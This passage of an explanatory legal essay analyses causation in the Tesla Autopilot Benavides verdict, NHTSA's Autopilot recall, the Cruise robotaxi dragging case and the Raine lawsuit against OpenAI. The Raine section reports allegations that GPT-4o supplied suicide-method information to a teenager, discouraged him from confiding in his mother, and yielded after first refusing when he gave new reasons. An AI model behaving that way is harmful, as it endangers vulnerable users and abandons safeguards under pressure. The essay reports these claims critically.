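McGee could still use Autopilot there, but the car limited the cruise control to 45 mph. He exceeded the limit by pressing the accelerator, which suspended the cruise control while Autosteer kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone with American Airlines trying to book a flight when the phone slipped out of his hand.

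As McGee reached for his phone, the car's cameras detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds, or about 150 feet, before the impact. McGee agreed afterwards that he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed, and that nothing had prevented him from stopping.

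The driver's testimony helped both sides. He said he knew that watching for stop signs was his job and that the car would not stop for them. But he also said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it not to hit a parked car. Bloom suggested that a juror might see him as a ship's captain who accepts responsibility for the voyage but trusts the first mate to avoid trouble.

### Proving a design defect in Florida

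The plaintiffs sued under strict product liability. They did not have to prove that Tesla had been careless, as they would in a negligence case, but they did have to prove that the car had a defect when it left Tesla and that the defect caused the injuries. A flaw in the design itself, shared by every car of the model, is a design defect. (Bloom dismissed a separate claim that Tesla had built this particular car wrongly, as Stempel (2025) reported.)

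Florida has two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This test is close to Hand's comparison of a precaution's burden with its benefit. The Florida Supreme Court held in 2015 that a plaintiff can win without proving an alternative design. A state statute helps manufacturers by requiring jurors to consider the state of the art when the product was made, in this case 2019.

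A plaintiff who relies on consumer expectations can thus say that the car should have stopped, without explaining how. Answering the but-for question still requires a specific alternative. Bloom's statement of Florida law included both the but-for test and the substantial-factor test, with the usual standard of proof.

The plaintiffs relied on two experts, forensic engineer Alan Moore and autonomous-systems safety specialist Mary Cummings. They mainly proposed keeping Autopilot off roads like this one and monitoring drivers more strictly.

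### Keeping Autopilot off Card Sound Road

There was strong evidence that Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, which is often called geofencing. The car's navigation system already identified the type of road, and the car used this to limit the cruise control to 45 mph. Tesla already blocked Autosteer when a door was open, when the seatbelt was unfastened or when the car was going over 90 mph, and its expert accepted that it could have blocked it by road too. In 2017, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

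In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the lack of geofencing did not make the car defective. More than 70 models on sale in 2019 had driver assistance, and by Tesla's count only the Cadillac CT6 had geofencing. Tesla considered the CT6 a poor comparison because its system let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Industry guidance let drivers choose where to use such systems, and Tesla added that geofencing would have denied careful drivers a useful feature on other roads. These are reasonable points about what was normal in 2019, but they are less persuasive about this road, since Tesla's own manual told drivers not to use Autosteer on it.

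In the causal argument, geofencing would certainly have kept Autosteer off, so McGee would have been steering. Because the car would have drifted if he looked away for long, he would have left the phone on the floor or looked up sooner. He would then have seen the intersection, which he had driven through dozens of times, and braked. McGee was already controlling the speed with his foot, so geofencing would have taken away only the automatic steering and perhaps his belief that the car would protect him.

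Tesla argued that McGee would have crashed anyway. Moore conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run that stop sign without it. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say he would not have been using his phone. She knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other people.

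Bloom let the jury decide. She accepted that no design change could guarantee that McGee would have left the phone alone, but the plaintiffs only had to show what was likely. Moore relied on the car's logs, which showed 23 forced shutdowns of Autopilot for inattention in the three months McGee had owned the car, and roughly one warning every ten miles. Bloom thought it reasonable to infer that he was more distracted with Autopilot than without it.

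The logs are weak evidence because the car counted these warnings only while Autopilot was on. McGee used it for 84 to 91 percent of his driving time, and there is no comparable count for the rest, so he may have been a careless driver in any car. The plaintiffs' better argument is that Autosteer removed a physical cue. A driver who looks down for several seconds at 62 mph on a two-lane road will usually feel the car wander. This probably makes it more likely than not that McGee would have looked up in time without Autosteer, but nobody tested it, and a juror could reasonably have disagreed.

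### Monitoring the driver

Tesla judged whether drivers were paying attention by measuring how much they turned the steering wheel. After three unheeded warnings, Autopilot shut off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. The software treated a drive as over when the driver shifted into park. McGee would pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and turn Autopilot on again an average of 2.5 minutes after a strikeout. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash, and another warning would have triggered a second.

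Moore proposed suspending Autopilot for a week after a strikeout, and argued that with this rule Autopilot would have been off when McGee reached the intersection. Tesla replied that the rule would have changed the timing of all the earlier strikeouts, so nobody could know whether a suspension would have been in effect that day. Bloom called Tesla's argument persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh.

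The strikeout on the day of the crash largely answers Tesla's objection. If a suspension had already been running, Autopilot would have been off. If no suspension had been running and McGee had driven as he did, the strikeout would have started one. The objection is stronger against another version in the plaintiffs' papers, which imposes a suspension only after three forced shutdowns, because the outcome would then depend on how many he had already had.

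Moore also argued that McGee, who clearly liked using Autopilot, would have driven more carefully to avoid losing it. His evidence was conversations with Tesla owners, which he called an empirical study although he had not recorded names or dates. Bloom admitted the opinion. She noted that Tesla later adopted a one-week suspension, a kind of evidence whose problems come up again in the ChatGPT lawsuits. She also reasoned that stricter suspensions would have either improved McGee's driving or made him much more likely to be locked out.

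A third possibility is that McGee could have avoided strikeouts while looking at the floor, because a driver only had to keep a hand on the wheel. The car detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash.

Cummings argued that Tesla should have used a camera to watch the driver's face, which would have detected sooner that McGee was not paying attention. After the earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had called steering-wheel movement a poor measure of attention. Tesla responded that only four cars in 2019 had such cameras, and that a warning meant for drivers who drift into complacency would not have helped one as reckless as McGee.

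The timing is the harder problem for Cummings. A car at 62 mph needs roughly 280 feet to stop if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, so the warning had to come at least three seconds before the impact to prevent the crash entirely. The camera would have raised an alarm only after McGee had looked down for a few seconds. He said only that it all happened very fast. A camera would probably have saved Benavides if he had been looking down for ten seconds, but it might only have made the impact less severe if he had been looking down for four.

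### Braking for the parked car

The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have warned McGee or braked when its cameras detected the intersection. Cummings found that the cameras detected the stop sign from about 200 feet away. Based on the layout Tesla's expert used in his tests, the Tahoe was then about 340 feet ahead. Immediate hard braking would have stopped the car with plenty of room, and an alarm would have given a quick driver just enough time. This argument requires much less guessing about McGee than the others.

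Proving a defect was much harder. Tesla said the detections came from software running in "shadow mode", which recorded data for future development and had no connection to the brakes. Emergency braking at the time was designed to respond to the rear of a car ahead in the same lane. Braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms, and the same concern led Uber's engineers to delay braking in their test cars. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, and the two sides disagreed about whether that turned off the emergency braking.

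Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo. Bloom excluded his first set of tests, in which cars approached the back of a target at 25 mph in daylight, because they were too unlike the crash. She admitted the night tests, in which cars drove at about 61 mph toward the side of a black 2010 Tahoe. In one set, a robot drove and a flashing red light matched the timing of the one at the crash site. Tesla reported that none of the cars could have avoided the crash. The plaintiffs thought the tests were unfair because Harrington had left the driver-assistance features off, and Bloom said she would probably tell the jury that the features were off.

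These tests are good evidence that no ordinary car in 2019 would have braked in time. They are irrelevant to the other two proposals, because how well a Mercedes brakes does not show whether McGee would have looked down if he had been steering. The plaintiffs faced the same trade-off as Grimstad's widow. They had a clear causal story for automatic braking, but little evidence that a reasonable carmaker would have offered it. They had better evidence that a reasonable carmaker would have offered geofencing, but a less clear story about how it would have prevented the crash.

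Two smaller theories, about training and warnings, depended on what McGee would have done with better information. Bloom excluded Moore's opinion that more training would have helped, because he never specified what Tesla should have taught. She allowed Cummings to testify about training and warnings, because McGee had said he expected the car to avoid collisions. Under Florida law, a claim over a warning usually fails if the driver did not read it, as in Robertson's example of the product user. McGee had not read the manual, and the plaintiffs blamed Tesla for making it hard to find on the touchscreen. Tesla pointed out that he had not read the paper manuals for his other cars either.

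### Was McGee the only cause?

Tesla's central defense was that McGee alone caused the crash. As a factual matter, it claimed that he would have crashed in any car. On proximate cause, it argued that a carmaker does not insure the public against reckless drivers, and cited a Florida decision that a product does not cause an injury merely by giving someone "the opportunity to be careless". It also cited a case in which a court refused to blame an airplane's design after a pilot had skimped on his checks. The plaintiffs' side agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds.

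Bloom rejected the idea that only one party could be responsible, because under Florida law an injury can have several proximate causes and a defendant's conduct need not be the main one. She found enough evidence that Autopilot's design had led drivers, McGee in particular, to rely on it too much. This evidence also weakened the argument that McGee's carelessness was a superseding cause. The plaintiffs said his carelessness would have to be bizarre or extraordinary to relieve Tesla of liability, and Tesla's logs contained 23 earlier examples of his inattention.

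A jury could find two causes here. McGee would have stopped if he had watched the road, and he would probably have watched the road if Autopilot had been unavailable. Both can be true because the design contributed to the crash through his inattention. Robertson's third step is to correct the defendant's conduct and change nothing else. Tesla in effect treated McGee's looking down as something that would stay the same, while the plaintiffs treated it as a result of having Autopilot on. Tesla's version is right only if he would have looked down for just as long in an ordinary car, which the jury had to decide.

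The verdict does not show which of the proposed changes persuaded the jurors. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* treats it as support for the geofencing and driver-monitoring theories. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, a commentary by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, instead describes the defect as the car's failure to recognize the Tahoe and brake. Tesla has argued that this uncertainty is a reason for a new trial, because the verdict cannot stand if any one of the theories lacked sufficient evidence.

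### How the damages work

The jurors valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. They divided responsibility between McGee and Tesla, and Tesla owed only its share of those losses.

| | Benavides's parents | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensatory damages | $59.0 million | $70.0 million | $129.0 million |
| McGee's share (67%) | $39.5 million | $46.9 million | $86.4 million |
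| Tesla's share (33%) | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200.0 million |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6 million |

McGee was not a defendant at this trial. He had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

Tesla's 33 percent is its share of responsibility, not the probability that a defect contributed to the crash. The jurors first had to find it more likely than not that the defect was a cause, and only then did they compare Tesla's fault with McGee's. If they had thought there was only a 33 percent chance that a defect contributed, Tesla would have owed nothing. The but-for test does not rank causes, so there is no formula for dividing the fault.

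The jury awarded punitive damages against Tesla alone. According to Hanson Bridgett, the jurors had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a higher standard of proof than the rest of the case required. The plaintiffs had presented evidence of other Autopilot crashes, Elon Musk's statements about what Teslas could do, and how Tesla had handled the crash data.

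The division of fault may still affect the punitive award. Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. If based on the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded. If based on Tesla's share, it would be about $128 million, which would cut the punitive award by $72 million. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its compensatory share, about $43 million.

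### The ruling of February 2026 and the appeal

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and several supporters filed briefs on July 9, 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorney general of Florida, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds liability, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a page tracking the case, listed the appeal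 as pending after those filings. The Chamber objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding on causation, because in 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in another fatal Autopilot case, on evidence that Tesla calls materially identical.

### Earlier Autopilot trials

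Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, held in California in 2023. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot had malfunctioned and steered a Model 3 off a highway, but the jurors found no manufacturing defect. The driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School.

The plaintiffs there claimed that the car itself had made the fatal mistake. If the driver had steered off the road, the crash could be explained without a defect in Autopilot, so evidence that he had been drinking directly countered their claim. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs agreed that McGee had made the fatal mistake but argued that Tesla's design had made it more likely. Evidence of his carelessness could reduce Tesla's share of the fault, but it also fitted the plaintiffs' account of how Autopilot affects drivers. Another widely followed case might have tested a similar argument, but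 Tesla settled it on the eve of trial. The driver in that case, named Huang, was playing a game on his phone when his Tesla hit a concrete barrier.

Because Benavides and Angulo had done nothing wrong, McGee's 67 percent share of the fault reduced what Tesla owed them but did not eliminate it. If McGee had been injured and had sued Tesla himself, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states, according to Marquette Law School.

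## The Autopilot and Cruise recalls and causation across a fleet

The Benavides jury had to decide what one driver would have done on one road without Autopilot. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had already examined the same system in about two million cars to decide whether Autopilot's controls were allowing avoidable crashes and whether different controls would make them less frequent.

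The two questions can have different answers. Suppose Teslas on Autopilot crash r₀ times per million miles with one set of driver checks, and would crash r₁ times with stricter ones. Over M million miles, the stricter checks prevent

M × (r₀ − r₁)

crashes. If the stricter checks cause no crashes of their own, the average chance that they would have prevented any given crash under the old checks is

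1 − r₁/r₀.

If r₀ were 1.0 and r₁ were 0.8 crashes per million miles (invented figures), the stricter checks would prevent 200 of 1,000 crashes over a billion miles, which is a good reason for a recall. But each victim would have only a 20 percent chance of being among the 200, so a victim with no other evidence would lose in court. The chance exceeds one half only when r₀ is more than double r₁, a threshold that some American courts have used in toxic-exposure cases. Evidence about the particular crash, such as the driver's history of warnings, can raise or lower that chance.

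### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened its first inquiry in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it moved the inquiry to a deeper stage, EA22-002. Fortune (2022) reported that drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact, and that many had their hands on the wheel as Tesla required. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the crash.

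By August 2023, the investigators had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, reports that they set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 111, the driver had accidentally turned off Autopilot's steering, and in 145 the car lost grip, for example on a wet road.

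The first group included 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks down the 143 of these crashes that investigators studied in detail. For 109 of them, investigators could tell from the records how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes (54 percent), and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight.

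A driver at McGee's speed needs about three seconds of warning to stop, so an attentive driver would have avoided nearly all of the 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and probably some of the 42 in which it was visible for two to five. Drivers can fail to notice a visible hazard, as the dispute over Tempe showed, but five seconds allows for a slow reaction. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where investigators could tell how the driver responded, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

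### Inattention with and without Autopilot

These figures show that inattention was a but-for cause of many of the crashes, but not that Autopilot was. Drivers who braked in time for a stopped fire truck never entered the data, so a sample of crashes will contain many inattentive drivers whatever system the cars have. To isolate Autopilot's contribution, one would want the same visibility figures for Teslas that crashed with Autopilot off, which NHTSA's analysis doesn't include.

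The agency relied on other evidence. Drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks and crashed anyway, so the checks were not keeping them attentive enough. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks with a system that did so much of the driving. In the other systems it tested, lane-keeping paused when a driver nudged the wheel and then resumed. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then shut off its steering, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

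This is good evidence of a dangerous design, but it gives no value for r₀ − r₁. The agency did not need that value to seek a recall.

Causation is more direct in the 111 crashes in which drivers turned off Autosteer by accident. A push on the steering wheel switched it off but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed while drifting out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 cases studied in detail, the crash came less than five seconds after the push. If the push had switched off both functions, the car would have slowed noticeably, giving the driver a cue to take over.

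### The December 2023 recall

Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023, after about seven weeks of meetings with NHTSA. The filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), covers 2,031,220 vehicles. In it, Tesla conceded that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances, but stated that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. The recall therefore shows that Tesla agreed to change the software, but it is weak evidence of whether any owner could win a lawsuit.

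The cars received the fix as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

1. An optional setting that lets the driver start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With this setting, an accidental push on the wheel turns off the cruise control as well as the steering.
2. Stricter attention checks near stop signs and traffic lights off the highway.
3. Closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on.
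4. A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car can use a cabin camera.
5. Larger warnings, placed higher on the screen of the Model 3 and Model Y.

The remedy did not confine Autopilot to highways, the change with the strongest evidence of feasibility in the Benavides case. None of its five parts directly addressed loss of traction either. Tesla addressed that in a separate update, and NHTSA asked why the recall had not included the update.

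### Did the remedy work?

NHTSA closed its investigation on April 25, 2024 and the same day opened a new one, RQ24-009, to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in the three groups since the update. Nine were frontal, six involved loss of grip and five followed an accidental override.

It is hard to tell whether 20 crashes is a lot. In roughly the year to August 2023, the agency counted 216 crashes of these types, or about 18 a month. At that pace, there would have been about 80 in the four and a half months after the recall. But the difference between 80 and 20 doesn't show that the remedy prevented three quarters of the crashes. Tesla installed the update gradually, reports arrive late, and the count covers only cars that already had the update. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles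 those cars drove on Autopilot.

NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, split between cars with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had ever calculated how effective each part of the remedy would be. These are the numbers needed to estimate r₀ and r₁. The comparison has since become harder to repeat with new data, because nearly every car now has the update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows 2,007,492 vehicles repaired, which leaves fewer than 24,000 for comparison. Those cars may differ from the rest, for instance because they are parked most of the year. A before-and-after comparison would avoid that problem but would also pick up changes in traffic, hardware and the way people use the system.

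Drivers can also undo parts of the remedy. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and government testers found that drivers could change it while moving. The testers also covered the cabin camera and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. A suspended driver still has to get home, so the suspension helps only if that person drives more safely without Autopilot. Some drivers may switch to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable assistance package, which RQ24-009 excludes. Crashes involving Autopilot would then fall even if total crashes did not.

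A fix can also cause harm. Stricter emergency braking, for instance, can cause more false alarms. NHTSA separately investigated complaints that Teslas were slowing suddenly at higher speeds with nothing ahead in the lane. It closed that inquiry partly because of the "low demonstrated hazard", but noted that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed.

The Autopilot inquiry was apparently still open in October 2025, when the trade publication CBT News listed Autopilot among the systems under investigation. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

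A recall of Waymo's robotaxis gives a clearer sign of an inadequate fix. The cars had been driving past stopped school buses, and Waymo finished updating the affected vehicles on November 17, 2025. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that date, and the agency opened an inquiry into the remedy on November 6, 2026. This count isn't adjusted for miles driven either. But the cars have no driver whose habits could explain the incidents, and the update was supposed to make them stay stopped for school buses, so each new incident is direct evidence that it sometimes fails.

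### Crashes that regulators do not hear about

Fleet figures also depend on which crashes companies learn of and report. Tesla's cars send crash data over the cellular network, but mostly when an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to police. So Tesla misses many crashes, but most of its competitors wait for customers to file claims and may miss even more. That would make Tesla look worse only because it learns of a larger share of its crashes. NHTSA therefore examined the circumstances of each crash instead of relying on crash counts alone.

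In RQ24-009, NHTSA counts any crash in which Autopilot was on at some point in the preceding 30 seconds, so that crashes are still included if the system shut off just before impact. Late and incomplete reports are harder to fix. Tesla reported a fatal Full Self-Driving crash from November 2023 to the agency in June 2024, and NHTSA (2026) found more crashes in similar conditions when it reviewed Tesla's answers to its questions. By October 2025, the agency was also investigating whether Tesla complied with the crash-reporting rules. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records so heavily redacted that outsiders can learn little about what the systems did.

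### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had a much smaller fleet and could study one collision closely. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked just before reaching her, hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull out of traffic. The car then dragged her about 20 feet, reaching nearly 8 mph.

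The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the collision for the law firm that Cruise and General Motors had hired to investigate. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. One of the car's cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software never identified them as part of a person.

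It is less clear whether a careful driver would have avoided hitting her at all. At 19 mph, someone who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about two seconds of warning to stop. A driver who reacted only when she landed in the lane would almost certainly have hit her. A driver who slowed on seeing a pedestrian in front of the Nissan, or braked as soon as the Nissan hit her, might have stopped in time or hit her at a lower speed. The Cruise software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan before they collided, but it did not slow the car in response to the danger next to it.

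### Dividing the injuries

The woman was hurt in three successive events, and a different post-collision setting would have changed only the last. If the robotaxi had stayed where it stopped, she would not have been dragged, but the Nissan and the robotaxi's first impact would still have injured her. If the robotaxi had stopped before reaching her, only the Nissan would have injured her.

Courts divide damages this way when the evidence allows it, as Hand did when he separated the barge's collision damage from its sinking. The closest modern precedents involve cars whose design made an ordinary crash worse. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker can be liable for the injuries its design added, even if the design did not cause the crash. It can be hard to prove which injuries were added. Scrapes from the road surface point to the dragging, but a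 broken leg might have come from any of the three events.

Federal appeals courts have disagreed over who bears the burden of proof when it is unclear which injuries a safer design would have prevented. In *Huddell v. Levin* (1976), the Third Circuit required the plaintiff to prove what injuries would have remained with a safer design. The Eighth Circuit rejected that approach in *Mitchell v. Volkswagenwerk* (1982), holding that a plaintiff who shows that the design was a substantial factor in an injury that cannot be divided can recover for all of it, unless the defendant proves how to apportion it. Applied to the Cruise collision, the Eighth Circuit's rule would make the company pay for a broken leg whose cause is uncertain. No court had to choose between the rules because Cruise settled with the woman, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million.

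### The Cruise recall and California's response

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after certain collisions. It reported that a car running the new software would have remained stationary on October 2. This is a but-for claim about a single event, and a fairly strong one, since the change acts directly on the car and does not depend on a driver's response. Staying put is not always safer, however, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash, which was the reason for the old setting.

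In its recall report, Cruise also estimated that collisions with a similar risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles under the old software. Its cars had driven roughly five million miles without anyone at the wheel, so the estimate implies an expected 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions by then, and a 5 to 39 percent chance of at least one. A single collision is compatible with the estimate but cannot confirm it. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the same rates would produce between one collision every two years and five a year. That range is too wide for a regulator to judge how urgent the fix was, but it is enough to justify a software update that costs little per car.

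Without waiting for the estimate, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver on October 24, 2023, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger service, suspended Cruise's permit too. The department found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information about them. Neither agency had to show which of the woman's injuries a better setting would have prevented, or whether human drivers would carry the same passengers more safely.

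The misrepresentation charge concerned the dragging, which the department said Cruise had not disclosed at a meeting the day after the collision. Cruise said it had played the full video. The law firm's investigation concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end of the video, and that Cruise employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, which imposed a $1.5 million penalty in 2024.

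## The ChatGPT suicide lawsuits and weakened safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had used ChatGPT for about seven months, at first for homework and later for hours a day to talk about his distress. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They argue that OpenAI could have interrupted those conversations but chose settings that let them continue.

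Cruise's fix for its robotaxis acted directly on the car. The safeguards the Raines propose would have had to work through Adam, or through someone who could help him, and his death was his own act. No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable, and most of what is publicly known comes from the two sides' filings. (In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 to reach a counselor.)

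### What the Raines allege

The parents' complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), includes claims for design defect, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model Adam was using, gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and continued the conversation after he had described several attempts.

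OpenAI's software also scored each message for signs of self-harm. By the parents' count, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age. The Raines say the flags never ended a conversation or led anyone to contact them.

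If these figures are right, foreseeability is easier to prove here than in most negligence cases. Any company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be suicidal. The question here is narrower: what would a careful company do about one account that its own software had flagged hundreds of times?

### The safeguards OpenAI could have set differently

The Raines' simplest proposal is that ChatGPT should have stopped conversations about suicide just as it already refused requests for copyrighted text, such as the full text of a book. According to the Raines, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, called for categorical refusal of such requests but told the model only to "take extra care" with suicide. The copyright refusals are good evidence that a firm refusal was feasible for suicide too.

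It is weaker evidence of what a refusal would have achieved. In the book example, ChatGPT declines one request and the user can carry on with another. "Stopping" could therefore mean refusing to discuss methods or ending the conversation. Ending the conversation would have cut off any encouragement, but a person in crisis may take that as one more rejection, so a careful developer might decide against it. It is much easier to argue that a careful developer would have made ChatGPT refuse to discuss methods. ChatGPT would also have had to keep refusing, because the Raines say that it sometimes resisted a request and then gave in when Adam offered another reason for asking.

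OpenAI's own test results may explain why the refusals were unreliable. The Raines cite a document OpenAI published with the later GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single questions about self-harm instructions but 73.5 percent in multi-turn conversations. The lower figure comes from test conversations, so it is not the chance that the model would have handled Adam's well. It is mainly relevant to breach, since OpenAI could have run the multi-turn tests before releasing GPT-4o.

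The Raines also argue that OpenAI should have acted on its automated flags. The effect would have depended on what triggered action. The last image Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored zero for self-harm risk, so a rule based only on a single high score would have missed it. A rule based on ten flags in a week would have triggered action by April at the latest.

Counting flags also reduces false alarms. The Raines cite a claim that the software is up to 99.8 percent accurate. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If the software caught all of those and wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of the rest, a million messages would produce 500 correct flags and about 2,000 false ones, so four flags in five would be wrong. 377 flags on one account are therefore a much better reason to call someone's parents than a single flag.

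Human review would still be expensive. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about a million people if it has 700 million weekly users. In Hand's terms, the burden is large if employees must review every such account but small if the software only switches to stricter refusals.

An alert to the parents would have had to reach them and prompt them to act, and their action would have had to help. Grimstad's widow lost because of a similar chain of conditions, but hers all had to hold within a few seconds. The Raines describe four attempts between March 22 and April 4, all of which Adam told ChatGPT about, and they need only one of these opportunities to have worked. If each alert had a 20 percent chance of leading to effective help, four independent alerts would have a 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, chance of at least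 one success. The chances are not really independent, because whatever made one alert fail might make the next one fail too.

Third, they propose that OpenAI should have kept its earlier rules. In an amended complaint filed in October 2025, they alleged that the company's 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that a May 2024 version required it to stay in the conversation. They say OpenAI took suicide off its list of prohibited content in February 2025. They also say Adam's chats rose from a few dozen a day in January to about 300 in April, while the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 percent.

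A company can hardly call a rule infeasible if it used to follow it. But the causal evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, so he never used it under the 2022 rule. The rise after February 2025 might reflect the new rule, his worsening condition or both, and there is no comparison case to separate these explanations. A written rule also affects a model only through training, so the model's behavior may not have changed on the date the rule was published. Running versions of the model trained under the old and new rules on his actual conversations would provide much better evidence, and OpenAI is best placed to do that.

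### OpenAI's answer

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI offered its sympathies to the family and said the complaint quoted selectively from chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. NBC News and other outlets reported the main points of OpenAI's formal answer, filed in November 2025.

- ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.
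- He broke the terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protections.
- He had serious risk factors for years beforehand, including recurring suicidal thoughts, and had told ChatGPT that people he turned to had not responded.
- He also got information from other sources, including another AI service.

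The referrals are relevant to breach because they show that the system was doing something. The Raines gain little on causation by arguing for more referrals, because if 100 did not help, one more probably would not have. But the referrals also suggest that the system often detected the danger, which strengthens the argument that it should then have done something else.

The terms of use are a weaker defense. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse of a product defeats causation only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A chatbot maker can easily foresee that teenagers will use its product without permission, and the Raines say the software had Adam's age. Adam's conduct could still reduce what OpenAI owes, because California lets jurors divide fault in product cases.

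The parents' own complaint contains evidence of the earlier risk factors, since it quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But a victim's vulnerability generally does not excuse a defendant. If a vulnerable person would have survived without the defendant's conduct, that conduct is a cause of his death, even if a less vulnerable person would have been unaffected. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on the stronger claim that Adam's condition would have led to his death anyway.

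### Substantial factor in California

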